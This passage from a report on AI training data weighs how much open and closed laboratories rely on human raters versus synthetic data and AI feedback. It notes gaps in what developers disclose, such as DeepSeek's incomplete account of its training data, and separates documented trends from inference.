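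Almost all this evidence comes from companies and institutes that release downloadable models. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in the table only in 2022. The apparent trend therefore reflects both a change in practice and a change in who publishes. Open developers may rely on synthetic data partly because they cannot afford millions of expert judgments, and a richer closed laboratory might buy many more. The news reports about xAI and OpenAI show that such companies were still paying people for training data in late 2025, but they do not show what share of the data those people supplied.

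Developers who release a model don't always disclose its training data either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reported in April 2025 that the exact composition of the examples DeepSeek used to start training was still unknown, as was the data for its main stage of reinforcement learning. Even so, Lambert calls DeepSeek's account the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model.

The growth of AI feedback and checkable rewards among open developers is therefore documented, as is OpenAI's use of user feedback. It is only an inference that closed laboratories now use fewer human judgments overall, and it could be wrong if they have added synthetic data without cutting back on raters. A laboratory could settle the question by publishing how many judgments people made in each format and how much of its synthetic data depended on those judgments.
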